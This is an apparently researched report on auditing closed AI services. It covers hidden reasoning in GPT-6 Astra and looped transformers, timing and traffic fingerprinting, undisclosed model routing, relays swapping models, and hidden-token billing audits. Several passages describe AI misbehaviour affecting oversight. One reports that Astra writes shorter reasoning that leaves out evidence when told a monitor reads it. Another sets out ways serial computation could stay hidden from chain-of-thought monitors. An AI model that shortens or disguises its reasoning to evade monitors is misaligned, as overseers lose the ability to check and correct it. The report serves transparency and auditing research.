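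Ward and colleagues used prompts and restrictions on the form of the answer to prevent written reasoning. Researchers can check that this worked on an open model because they can see every token. Restricting the visible answer of a closed model does not control what the service generates beforehand, so researchers also need the company to tell them that the service generated nothing before the answer.

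GPT-6 Astra made outside researchers more dependent on OpenAI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model, describes tests with reasoning switched off but mentions no plans to offer customers that setting. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a follow-up that used 37 of the 43 question sets, therefore ran Astra at low effort with an instruction to answer from recall. OpenAI's API reported zero reasoning tokens for all 71,000 responses in one group of experiments.

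Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the question sets, which left too few hard questions to determine its time horizon. A plain fit to the short-answer questions gave 150 minutes. The researchers then added ten imaginary sets of longer tasks, assumed that Astra would fail all of them, and got 19 minutes. They settled on a range of eight minutes to an hour. Commenters on the post mostly argued about the imaginary tasks, and one thought the data showed only that the horizon was probably above eight minutes. Neither the researchers nor the commenters compared the zero counts with response times.

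Subramani tested Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 prompts that require several facts in succession. Each prompt was run at least 20 times on each model, for 540 responses per model, and the API again reported zero reasoning tokens for all of them. One group of questions asks which element's atomic number equals the number of letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after. Each version of the question identifies Belgrade less directly than the last.

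| How the question identifies Belgrade | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

### How the researchers ruled out hidden text

Subramani gives three reasons to believe that Astra wrote no reasoning: the API reported zero reasoning tokens, the answers contained no reasoning, and Astra still got some of the hardest questions wrong.

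An answer that shows no reasoning is weak evidence that the model did none, because OpenAI hides the reasoning anyway. The count of reasoning tokens is better evidence, even though OpenAI reports it, because OpenAI charges for these tokens and would lose money by leaving some out. This makes a count of zero easier to believe than a suspiciously large one. OpenAI's own tests also found a large increase in what Astra could do without reasoning. OpenAI reported this as a safety concern, so it is unlikely to have invented the result. Still, the count and the tests both come from OpenAI, so they are not independent evidence.

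The errors are more interesting, because interpreting them doesn't require trusting OpenAI. Subramani estimates that a person who knew the facts could answer such questions in under two minutes. A model that was secretly writing out the steps should therefore rarely fail, but Astra failed the longest Belgrade question four times in five. This suggests that it wasn't writing out the steps for that question, but it isn't evidence about the questions that Astra always got right. The argument also assumes that Astra would rarely fail if it were allowed to reason, and Subramani gives no scores for that condition.

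A third study, *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, tested models on long chains of randomly generated arithmetic. The author planned to discard any response whose token count showed reasoning tokens, but Astra never used any. Astra could handle chains about four times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol could. Some of this advantage came from statistical shortcuts that let Astra guess the result without doing every step. When the author chose operations that defeated the shortcuts, Astra's lead over the other models was about threefold. The author tried the same test on Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, but Anthropic's system blocked the requests as apparent reverse engineering. Outside researchers may therefore need the provider's permission to run such tests, as well as its reasoning-token counts.

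None of these studies uses response time as a check. A fast answer would have limited how many hidden tokens the model could have produced, but only loosely. At 50 tokens a second, a model could produce 75 hidden tokens in the 1.5 seconds that Epoch AI estimated as Astra's fixed delay. A few notes about Belgrade's airport would take fewer. A normal response time could therefore rule out thousands of hidden tokens but not dozens, and dozens might be enough for questions like Subramani's.

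### Hesitation measured in tokens

In another line of research, psychologists treat the length of a model's reasoning as a sign of hesitation. *When AI Hesitates* (Lai, 2026) describes Lai's study with M. H. J. Lee, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, which adapts the Implicit Association Test for reasoning models. In the human version, psychologists time people as they sort words and images into categories. People are much slower when the task pairs White people with "bad" and Black people with "good" than when the pairings are reversed, and psychologists take the difference as a sign of implicit bias.

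Lai reports that models sorting words under similar rules "took longer" over pairings that defied common stereotypes, and introduces the idea in terms of response time. However, the researchers counted reasoning tokens, so the study does not show that anyone could have detected the difference by timing the responses.

Counting tokens was the sensible choice because a queue or a slow network doesn't change the count. Whether the same pattern would appear in response times depends on how large the differences were compared with the noise in the service. At 50 tokens a second, for example, a difference of 20 tokens would take 0.4 seconds. Averaging over hundreds of requests could detect that difference, but it is far too small to interpret in a single chatbot answer.

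Inferring effort from length can also mislead, whether length is measured in seconds or tokens. Lai treats more reasoning tokens as more effort. In one of OpenAI's evaluations, however, telling Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning could make it write disproportionately little, even though the task was the same. A short pause therefore doesn't prove that a model found a question easy, even if the model spent the whole pause reasoning.

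### No validated detector based on time alone

No one appears to have published a validated way to detect hidden written reasoning from response time alone. Validation would require testing the method on responses where it is known from another source whether there was hidden reasoning, and reporting the rates of missed reasoning and false alarms.

The closest published work does not establish whether timing can reveal hidden reasoning. *Time Will Tell* studied only ordinary answers, and the published relay audits give too few response times from honest relays to estimate the false alarm rate.

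The gap may exist partly because suitable test responses are hard to find. With a closed model, the right answers would have to come from the provider's own count. With an open model, researchers can see all the reasoning, but they would normally run the model on their own machines. A detector that worked there might fail on a commercial service, where *Time Will Tell* found a much weaker link between response time and token count.

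The lack of a validated detector may matter less than it seems when a model writes a large amount of reasoning. A user can notice a 40-second wait without a detector, and even with more precise timing could not tell whether reasoning, a queue or a web search caused it.

### Running the same layers again

In most language models, each token goes through a stack of layers once, and each layer refines the result of the one before. A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, runs some of the layers more than once.

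Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built such a model with 3.5 billion parameters. Two opening layers P convert the text x into an internal representation e. A block R of four layers then works on an internal state s, which starts out random, and two closing layers C turn the final state into probabilities p for the next token:

e = P(x)

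sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1 to r

p = C(sᵣ)

The number of passes, r, is adjustable. The model has eight distinct layers, but with 32 passes a token goes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. During training, Geiping and colleagues chose r at random for each sequence, with an average of about 32, so that the model would work with different values of r.

The extra passes made a large difference on some tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the model solved none with a single pass and between 35% and 42% with 32 passes, depending on how strictly the researchers marked the answers. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to a passage, it improved little after about eight passes. The model also wrote out its steps on the maths problems, so the extra passes did not replace written reasoning.

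The operator can fix the number of passes for a whole query or let it vary from token to token. To vary it, Geiping and colleagues compared the model's predictions after each pass with those from the previous pass and stopped when the two were almost the same. Questions about moral scenarios took an average of 3.5 more passes per token than high-school maths. Stopping early barely affected quality, and the model scored 5.56 on a conversation test, compared with 5.63 at the standard setting.

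### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

Recurrent depth became a public controversy in early September 2026. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved Astra's performance but would make less of the model's thinking visible. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, the article likened the technique to that of Geiping and colleagues and reported that OpenAI was limiting its use to keep the written reasoning legible.

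Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours that the depth of the computation in Astra "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". Depth here means the number of steps that must happen one after another. Pachocki neither confirmed nor denied that Astra uses loops. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers*, Raschka considers looping highly likely but notes that OpenAI had not confirmed it, and that Pachocki's comparison would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers.

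Press coverage was less careful. In *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, in *Fortune*, Kahn (2026) presents the use of recurrent depth as a fact. Kahn also writes that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited it, which would nearly confirm its use, but Pachocki's statement, which Raschka reproduces, does not mention looping. The number of passes is even less certain, and the estimate of three or four in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* is openly a guess.

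Some critics objected to the technique itself. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote on X that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Others whom Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra than about the precedent, which might lead competitors to build models whose reasoning nobody could read. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that even if the depth is low today, OpenAI might easily be able to increase it later. Geiping and colleagues' model shows that such an increase is possible, since it could use 64 passes even though it rarely used that many in training.

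OpenAI confirmed that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor. In its tests, a second model that read the written reasoning to detect misbehaviour did worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the difference arose because Astra wrote shorter reasoning that left out the evidence, and more often wrote almost nothing. Astra was also much better at following instructions about the form of its reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, it followed them 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol.

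Whether recurrence caused any of this is in dispute. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes do not explain the increase in control. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports that OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak attributes the decline in monitorability to more intelligent models. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) gives three causes: models now mix reasoning with tool use and communication, they have become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining has made them more capable without it. The essay does not discuss Astra's reported loops.

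Subramani doesn't accept greater intelligence as an explanation, because some specific mechanism must let Astra retrieve and combine more facts before it writes anything. Looping is a plausible mechanism, since each pass gives the model another chance to look up a fact in its early layers. Raschka thinks any more capable model should produce shorter reasoning. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller relative of Sol, uses 80% more tokens than Sol for similar performance, and few people take this as evidence that Sol has hidden reasoning.

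Comparing Astra with an otherwise identical model without loops would settle the dispute, but neither side has that comparison, and only OpenAI could run it. OpenAI's statement in the system card is also too narrow to support the argument, because it concerns Astra's control over its written reasoning, while Subramani's results concern Astra's ability to answer without any written reasoning.

### What extra passes would do to response times

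If a model makes the same number of passes for every token, every token takes longer. As a rough guide:

time per token ≈ (layers outside the loop + passes × layers in the loop) × time per layer

A user can measure the time per token but none of the terms on the right. A model that runs 32 layers twice does about as much work per token as one that runs 64 layers once. Raschka discusses Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model that runs its 22 layers twice. It needs about as much computation and storage for intermediate results as a model with 44 separate layers. The two designs might not run at exactly the same speed on real hardware, but an outsider would have to know the hardware very well to use the difference to tell them apart.

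A looped model is not necessarily slow. Raschka describes a research project, SMELT, that ran half of a model's layers twice but made the layers narrower to keep the computation per token about the same. The time per token would then not reveal the loop.

The reported size of the effect makes any extra passes in Astra even harder to detect from timing. If Astra's depth is at most twice that of GPT-4, extra passes could at most roughly double the time per token, other things being equal. Ordinary load can also double it, as the GPT-4o measurements in *Time Will Tell* and the batching tests by Barazandeh and colleagues showed. Averaging over many requests would reduce this noise, but the user would still need a version of Astra without the extra passes for comparison.

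Other methods of measuring a model's design from outside have the same limit. The formula by Ellis and colleagues estimates the number of layers a prompt passes through, so it would count a layer that runs twice as two layers. Epoch AI timed Astra to study how it handles long prompts, and extra passes would have made the measured time rise more steeply with prompt length, just as extra layers would.

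Timing is more likely to reveal a variable number of passes, because tokens that needed more computation would arrive later. But speculative decoding also makes easy text arrive faster than hard text, so an observer who saw this pattern in Astra could not identify its cause, just as Carlini and Nasr could not with GPT-4.

A model designed to vary its number of passes does not always vary in timing. ByteDance's Ouro, another looped model, can choose which of its four passes supplies the output, but Raschka found that the published software computes all four every time and then picks one. Its timing would therefore reflect a fixed amount of work per token.

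Some extra computation would hardly affect the timing. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* also tested filler, which consisted of counting tokens added to the end of the prompt that contained no information about the problem. Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 raised Astra's score on competition maths by 12 points, from 77%, but filler lowered its score on one set of questions about strategic scheming. A model processes such tokens during prefill, and at the rate Epoch AI measured for GPT-5.6 Terra, 500 of them would take about three milliseconds. A user who did not know about the filler could not have detected the extra computation from the delay or the reasoning-token count.

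*Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* raises a similar possibility for looped models. As a model processes each token, it stores intermediate results for later tokens to use. Geiping and colleagues found that they could save memory by letting later passes overwrite the results of earlier ones. Suppose a model makes ten passes per token but has room for only five sets of results. The sixth pass overwrites the first pass's results, so the next token's first pass can read the previous token's sixth-pass results. The chain of computation can grow longer with every token without going through readable text, even though each token still gets ten passes and takes the same time.

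OpenAI has not disclosed how Astra stores these results, so we can conclude only that limiting the passes per token may not limit the hidden reasoning over a whole answer. This is one reason to define a measure of how much computation can happen between readable steps, as Redwood Research's *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* tries to do.

A user who judged hidden work by the total wait could draw the wrong conclusion about Astra. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports simulations in which the model took about 40 minutes per task on a test of computer use, while GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes and scored lower. Astra could have saved that time by making fewer mistakes and writing fewer steps, even though it might be doing more computation per token.

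No one appears to have published a timing test of Astra's reported recurrence. The outside evidence about its internal reasoning comes from the accuracy of its answers. This evidence shows that Astra can do more before its first token than earlier OpenAI models could, but it doesn't show whether Astra runs the same layers again to do it.

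## Telling tool calls and model switching from timing patterns

A pause that looks like hidden reasoning may come from a tool call, and a change of pace may come from a switch to another model. Several research groups have trained classifiers to recognise tools, agents and models from encrypted traffic, and some succeed more than 85% of the time. But these classifiers mostly choose from a short list of possibilities that the researchers had recorded beforehand, which a user who notices an odd pause in a chatbot's answer doesn't have.

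### Tools that run on the provider's servers

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) came closest to the chatbot user's position in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*. They recorded the encrypted traffic between a user and 50 popular GPTs, which are custom versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions and tools. The tools run on OpenAI's servers, so the recordings could show a tool call only through its effect on what reached the user.

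Their method, AgentPrint, divides each recording into 1,800 equal slices of time and counts the packets and bytes that travelled in each direction during each slice. A neural network then learns which patterns belong to which GPT. Using 7,311 recordings, AgentPrint identified the GPTs with an F1 score of 0.866. This score combines precision (how many attributions to a GPT were correct) with recall (how many of that GPT's recordings the classifier caught):

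F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An F1 score lies closer to the lower of precision and recall. A precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, for example, give an F1 score of 0.67, below their ordinary average of 0.75. AgentPrint's F1 score of 0.866 is an average over the 50 GPTs. AgentPrint identified the right GPT 86.7% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing, and told five broad kinds of behaviour apart with 94.1% accuracy.

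Some of the recordings show why this works. A web search produced one burst of traffic during retrieval and another during the summary. A GPT that drew diagrams sent some text, then paused for a long time while waiting for a slow outside service. Another GPT, which searched the scientific literature, used a fast service and sent its text almost immediately. A conversation without tools produced fairly even traffic. A tool call can therefore cause a long pause or hardly any, and the amount of data helps identify it. AgentPrint uses both timing and data volume, so its scores don't show how well timing alone would work.

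The experiment's design also made the GPTs easier to recognise. Zhang and colleagues left out GPTs that behaved like ordinary ChatGPT and wrote prompts that reliably triggered each remaining GPT's special functions. In everyday use, someone might ask an email-writing GPT a question about health, and it would answer without using its tools. None of the six traffic patterns the researchers illustrate is a long silence in which a model reasons without a tool, which is what an auditor would most need to tell apart from a slow tool call.

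The researchers were concerned about privacy, and recognising which GPT someone uses is enough to suggest personal details. Someone who often uses a medical GPT may be a doctor. The researchers used the GPTs that 49 volunteers preferred to rank 12 occupation groups for each person, and the right group was among the top three 69.1% of the time.

### Tools that run elsewhere

Other studies monitored agents, programs in which a model carries out a task in several steps by calling tools, from places a chatbot user cannot reach. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, recorded all traffic on the computers running the agents, including traffic between the agents and their tools. When Claude Code fetched a web page, the recording showed the computer looking up the site's address and downloading the page. When it searched the web, it passed the search to the model's provider, so the recording showed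 mostly traffic with that provider. A search on the provider's side therefore looked much like ordinary use of the model, even from the agent's own computer.

Li and colleagues used the ANT dataset, which covers 3,114 runs of 20 tasks, to test 13 existing traffic classifiers. They first tested whether the classifiers could tell if a run was malicious. All 13 were right more than 90% of the time, but only 20 of the 209 test runs were malicious, so a program that called every run harmless would have scored 90.4%. One classifier scored exactly that and caught 15% of the malicious runs, and seven of the 13 caught fewer than half. Four classifiers detected nearly all the attacks on websites but none of the runs in which an agent wrote malicious code or tried to escape a sandbox, a restricted environment for running programs. Attacking a website produces unusual network traffic, whereas writing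 malicious code looks like writing any other code.

The classifiers also had trouble identifying the purpose of a run. Choosing among five scenarios, they were right between 43.1% and 72.7% of the time. They often confused answering general questions with assessing scientific evidence, since both consist of searching, reasoning and writing.

The third test is the most relevant to explaining a pause, because the classifiers had to identify single steps, such as a search or a page download, from 47 types. The eight classifiers were right 35.5% to 46.2% of the time, far better than guessing, but most of their correct answers were for common steps. The ten most frequent types made up 72% of the steps and at least 91% of each classifier's correct answers. Related steps were hard to tell apart. For example, 37 of 204 page downloads were classified as searches.

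Li and colleagues could check these answers because the agents logged every step on the researchers' own machines. A closed provider keeps the equivalent logs for its own tools private, so outsiders cannot use them to train a classifier or check its results.

For *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built a website, sent six web agents to it 30 times each, and recorded when requests arrived at the site. They also recorded visits by people and three conventional web crawlers. A classifier given the timing of a whole visit identified the type of visitor, out of ten, with 85.7% accuracy, but its F1 score was only about 0.3 after the first few requests.

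ChatGPT's agent sent its requests in short bursts with long pauses between them. Seven of its 30 visits lasted about 700 seconds, far longer than the rest. Kang and colleagues write that the pauses "likely reflect" waiting on the agent's side, perhaps for confirmation or for extended reasoning. They could only suggest a cause, even though they had chosen the task, started the agent and built the website.

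The table shows where each group watched and how a tool call on the provider's servers would appear from there.

| Study | Where the researchers watched | What a tool call on the provider's servers looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (AgentPrint) | Between the user and ChatGPT | A change in the timing and amount of data sent to the user |
| Li and colleagues (ANT) | On the computer running the agent | Mostly traffic with the model's provider |
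| Kang and colleagues | At a website that the agents visited | At most a gap between requests, unless the tool contacts that website |

In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) explain why behaviour alone may never settle such questions. They wanted to find unapproved AI agents on company computers, and they argue that every agent could have a "behavioural twin", the same program connected to a service that isn't an AI model. In their test, two detection rules based on behaviour flagged every twin, while a detector that also checked which service the program was contacting flagged none. The study did not examine timing, but a slow tool call and an equally long stretch of reasoning are twins in much the same sense. A chatbot user can't tell them apart by checking the destination, because both happen behind a single connection to the provider, so the user has to rely on what the provider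 discloses, such as the count of web searches in Anthropic's usage record.

### Recognising a model by its traffic

Models differ in speed and in how they write, so their traffic differs too. Pouryousef and colleagues tested whether an eavesdropper could tell which of the ten models on their own server had produced an answer. Their classifier used 168 features of the encrypted traffic and identified the right model 97.7% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing.

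In a smaller test, the researchers trained the classifier on each group of features alone, and then on all the features except that group. A burst here is an unbroken run of packets in the same direction.

| Features | Accuracy with only these | Accuracy without these |
|---|---|---|
| All 168 | 95.7% | n/a |
| Bursts | 94.2% | 86.3% |
| Packet size | 87.8% | 95.8% |
| Timing | 66.5% | 95.7% |
| Order of packets | 48.0% | 95.8% |
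| Total volume and direction | 30.2% | 96.3% |

Timing features were useful on their own, but removing them made no difference when the classifier had the other features. This is partly because the burst features include how long bursts last and how far apart they are, which is also timing information.

Some of the signal may have had little to do with the models. The smallest burst in an answer hardly varied within any one model and took eight distinct values across the ten, so its size nearly identifies the model. Pouryousef and colleagues think this could reflect fixed records that the serving software adds to the stream. The size could change if somebody else hosted the same model. The typical gap between packets, by contrast, ranged from 19 to 52 milliseconds and overlapped between models.

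The classifier almost perfectly separated two models built on the same base, Qwen3-14B, but sometimes confused two models with different designs. Pouryousef and colleagues therefore describe the timing signal as a fingerprint of the deployed system rather than of the model's architecture. Their timings also mix generation time with serving effects, so a change in pace could come from a new model or from the same model after a software update.

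Adding instructions around the prompts without changing their meaning reduced the fingerprints' accuracy from 93.2% to 69.5%. Changing the temperature, a setting for how random the output is, reduced it to between 75.0% and 88.8%. Many commercial services also differ from the test by padding their packets or sending tokens in groups.

The same study looked at teams of two to five agents working together on a task. All the agents used the same small model, so only the work differed. The researchers removed every feature based on the amount of data and kept those that described the workflow, such as bursts, idle periods and the order of activity. They then had a classifier use only these features to identify which of ten kinds of task a team was doing. It was right 54.0% of the time when the agents spoke to one another directly and 58.7% when a central planner coordinated them, compared with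 10% for guessing. With all the features, accuracy was about 86% in both cases.

This is good evidence that the pattern of calls and pauses depends on the kind of work, but it also depends on how the team is organised. When the researchers trained a classifier on one arrangement and tested it on the other, accuracy with all features fell from 83% to 52%. The classifier also used an entire run to identify the task and did not determine what caused individual pauses.

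### From known models to an unknown one

A classifier trained on ten models can only output one of those ten. If a provider switches to an eleventh, the classifier will label it as whichever known model its traffic most resembles. Researchers call a test that includes only known models a closed-world test. It measures how accurately the classifier can tell those models apart, which is easier than identifying an unknown one.

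Pouryousef and colleagues' accuracy fell from 98.5% with five candidate models to 92.2% with twenty. With a simpler set of 35 features, it fell from 76.0% to 48.8%. A provider could be running far more than twenty models, including old versions, compressed copies and models that it doesn't sell separately. If users can't request one of these models, they can't record reference traffic for it.

When switches are rare, false alarms can outnumber correct ones, as they can for an eavesdropper looking for rare topics. Suppose a provider swaps the model for 10 of every 1,000 answers, and a classifier is right 97.7% of the time. It would catch about 10 swaps but also misidentify about 23 of the 990 genuine answers, so only three alarms in ten would be correct. A lasting switch is easier to confirm because a user can collect many answers from before and after it.

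In a second test of AgentPrint, Zhang and colleagues added recordings of 166 GPTs that the classifier was not meant to identify, and the typical F1 score stayed above 0.80. This is encouraging, but these GPTs supplied only 428 recordings, compared with 7,311 from the known ones. The result also shows only that the classifier can reject an unknown system, not that it can identify which model or tool that system is.

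Fingerprints also go out of date. Kang and colleagues warn that their classifier may get worse as agents change, and they did not test it on later versions. Epoch AI measured a noticeably different timing curve for GPT-6.1 Sol than for GPT-6 Sol. A user who saw that change without knowing about the update could have mistaken it for a secret substitution.

### How users noticed ChatGPT's routing

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The *GPT-5 system card* describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that picks between them in real time. The choice depends on the type and difficulty of the conversation, whether it needs tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". After users reach their usage limit, smaller versions of the models answer instead.

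With this design, slow answers were a normal part of GPT-5, so an extra switch would not have stood out by its speed.

A second kind of routing became controversial on 27 September 2025, when users reported that ChatGPT was passing some of their messages to a model they had not chosen. The next day, a user called Lex examined 48 exchanges in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (2025). The data ChatGPT sent with each answer named the model that produced it. For some messages this was "gpt-5-chat-safety", which OpenAI had not documented.

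A label in the service's own data therefore revealed the switch, and Lex published no response times. Other users noticed visible labels and changes in style. *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, a complaint on OpenAI's user forum, reports a notice that GPT-5 had written the reply while the menu still showed GPT-4o, and a tone that often became more filtered and less spontaneous. A change in tone may have led some people to look more closely, but the labels are much stronger evidence because the same model can vary its tone.

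Lex's data show that switching happened, but not exactly what triggered it. In one pair of messages, a plain request to condense the previous reply stayed with the chosen model, while a similar request with praise and a pet name for the chatbot went to the safety model. Lex concludes that any emotional or personal language could cause a switch, which is a lot to infer from 48 exchanges in one user's conversations.

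Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed the routing on 28 September in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. He said OpenAI had started testing a safety router, which could send sensitive or emotional messages to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for them. The router decided separately for each message, and any switch was temporary. OpenAI had mentioned such routing in a blog post early that month, but only for signs of "acute distress". The Decoder, a news site, pointed out that Turley's description was broader.

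Turley also said that ChatGPT would name the active model if a user asked. The Decoder reported that users otherwise received no notification, although forum users reported seeing labels. OpenAI later explained the label on a help page, which *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* (2025) quotes. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, subscribers objected as much to the lack of control as to the lack of disclosure, because they could not turn the routing off.

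OpenAI removed GPT-4o and the original GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026 (OpenAI, 2026), but similar complaints have continued. In *GPT-5.5 thinking silently routed to 5.4 for 8 days*, a user says that GPT-5.4 answered every message even though they had selected GPT-5.5. In *GPT-5.6 Luna appears in my usage statistics*, the evidence is again a label, the name of an unselected model in OpenAI's usage statistics. These are individual reports, and neither establishes the cause.

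The labels worked in September 2025 because OpenAI's systems recorded the switch accurately and sent the record to the user.

### Relays that substitute models

Relays have a stronger reason to hide a switch. Besides lowering the reasoning effort, a relay can charge for an expensive model and send the request to a cheap one. Lin and colleagues checked the ten commercial relays they studied for this with an auditing tool called GateScope. They did not ask the models to identify themselves, because a relay can easily add an instruction that changes the reply.

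GateScope instead examines models' answers to 55 questions about mathematics, science, recent events and geography. It records whether each answer is right, how many steps the model took to reach it, how long the steps are and how the answer is formatted. On the companies' official APIs, it identified 24 models with an average F1 score of 0.968. The researchers also tested five models that GateScope had not been trained to recognize, and it misidentified none of them as a model it had been trained on, so it avoided the main weakness of a closed-world test, at least for those five.

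On the official API, GateScope correctly identified 97% of GPT-5's answers. On the nine relays that offered GPT-5, the share identified as GPT-5's ranged from 13% to 97%, and it was below half on three of them. For Claude Sonnet 4, the share ranged from 58% to 97% across relays. A low share suggests that the relay used another model for some requests, although the relay could also have changed the answers by altering the prompts.

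Other checks added to the suspicion about some relays. In long conversations with GPT-4o, the official API returned one system fingerprint (a label for the configuration behind a response), while one relay returned four. After 24 turns, that relay's model correctly recalled earlier information in one of five conversations, compared with all five on the official API. Lin and colleagues say a weaker model or a secretly shortened conversation could explain this. Another relay charged 63% more than its published prices implied.

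Response times played a small part in the study by Lin and colleagues. They measured how much the times varied using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the average. On maths questions for GPT-4o, it was 0.63 on the official API and 1.10 on the most erratic relay. That relay also had the lowest share of answers that looked like GPT-4o's, at 47%, so both its timing and its content were suspect. Anyone relying on timing would have suspected the next most erratic relay, at 0.92, almost as strongly, but 93% of its answers looked like GPT-4o's. The researchers conclude that latency alone cannot show the cause.

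Their timing figures are also strangely regular. On the maths questions, the slowest answer took between 45.5 and 45.8 times as long as the fastest on the official API and all ten relays. On the science questions, the ratio was about nine for all eleven services. Separate measurements would almost never agree so closely, so the published ranges are probably not raw data and are weak evidence about latency. The evidence that relays substituted models comes from the content of the answers, so it does not depend on these ranges.

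## What an outside auditor of a closed AI product can rely on

Customers of a closed AI product pay for much that they cannot see. Sun and colleagues' 2025 paper on opaque services lists reasoning tokens, tool calls and messages between the provider's agents, and points out that customers can neither verify nor dispute them. Agent services sold by subscription can be even harder to check. In 2025, Manus charged $19 a month for 1,900 credits, enough for two or three complex tasks, and customers of such services could rarely work out what one task had cost.

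A dishonest provider could overstate the amount of work, or do cheaper work than it promised. Sun and colleagues combine the two in a formula, which for tokens amounts to

extra profit = (reported tokens × promised cost per token) − (actual tokens × delivered cost per token)

with a matching term for tool calls. If a provider generates 1,000 tokens, reports 1,500 and uses a model that costs half as much as the promised one, it charges for 1,500 units of work and pays for 500. Audits such as SWAP and GateScope look for cheaper work by judging the answers. They are little help in checking the amount, because a correct answer doesn't reveal how many tokens went into it.

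A single test of OpenAI's o3 model on a set of reasoning puzzles used 111 million tokens and cost $66,772. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation*, calculate that misreporting the hidden tokens by 30% could have cost the customer more than $12,000.

### Estimating the reasoning from the answer

Wang and colleagues' audit, PALACE, checks whether a reported count is plausible. It is a small language model that reads a question and its answer and estimates how many hidden tokens came between them. A separate program first sorts the question by subject, because some subjects need far more reasoning than others. During training, the model earned a reward for each estimate ŷ of a true count y:

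reward = max(0, 1 − |ŷ − y| / y)

An estimate of 1,500 for a true count of 2,000 earns 0.75, and one that is wrong by 100% or more earns nothing.

The researchers trained and tested PALACE on answers from DeepSeek-R1 and a related model, whose reasoning is public. The table gives results for one version of PALACE and for a much simpler program that used only the lengths of the question and answer.

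| Subject | PALACE: estimates within 33% | Lengths only: estimates within 33% | PALACE: error in the total | Lengths only: error in the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 88.4% | 67.9% | 4.8% | 1.3% |
| Maths | 63.8% | 27.1% | 6.7% | 2.2% |
| Coding | 58.4% | 45.0% | 7.8% | 1.5% |
| Medicine | 59.7% | 45.0% | 16.7% | 1.4% |

The high score on general questions partly reflects how similar they were in reasoning length. About 60% of them took between 500 and 1,100 reasoning tokens, whereas the middle 60% of the maths problems ranged from 2,000 to 10,000. An auditor who flagged every maths count more than 33% away from PALACE's estimate would wrongly flag over a third of the accurate ones. Wang and colleagues therefore look across many requests for a high share of suspicious counts or a large error in the total.

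For totals, though, the simple program did better than PALACE. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the program memorising the typical lengths in each dataset, which would not help a customer with unusual questions. PALACE partly shares this weakness, since it also has to learn what is normal for a particular model. The provider has to supply that training data, so an audit meant to serve the customer still starts with figures from the company being audited.

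### Committing to the hidden tokens

*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier audit proposed by several of the same researchers, requires more from the provider. The provider must record its hidden reasoning in a form that doesn't reveal the text and that it can't later change.

The provider first divides the reasoning into blocks. It uses a model the auditor chose to turn each token and each block into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents meaning. It then runs each token's embedding through a hash function, which produces a short code that changes completely if the input changes at all. The provider builds a Merkle tree from these codes by combining them in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, until one code remains. It gives this final code to the auditor.

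The auditor can later pick a token at random and ask for its embeddings and the neighbouring codes needed to recalculate the final code. For 1,024 tokens, that takes ten neighbouring codes. If the result doesn't match the original final code, the provider has changed something. If a provider reported 1,500 tokens but committed to only 1,000, the auditor would catch it by asking for one of the missing 500.

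A provider could get around this by adding filler before building the tree, so CoIn also uses two small neural networks to check whether sampled tokens fit their block and whether the block is relevant to the answer. CoIn detected 94.7% of cases on average when fabricated tokens outnumbered real ones three to one, but 40.1% when the provider had forged only 10% of the tokens. Sun and colleagues argue that a provider has less to gain from forging fewer tokens, but even a small percentage of a large company's revenue is a lot of money.

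Genuine reasoning can also look like filler, because models follow false leads. The network that compared blocks with answers misjudged about one genuine block in eight. CoIn gives the provider further chances by sampling more blocks, but if none of them passes, the customer may ask to see the original reasoning. A false alarm could therefore lead an honest provider to reveal the reasoning that CoIn was designed to keep secret.

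### One answer, many possible lengths

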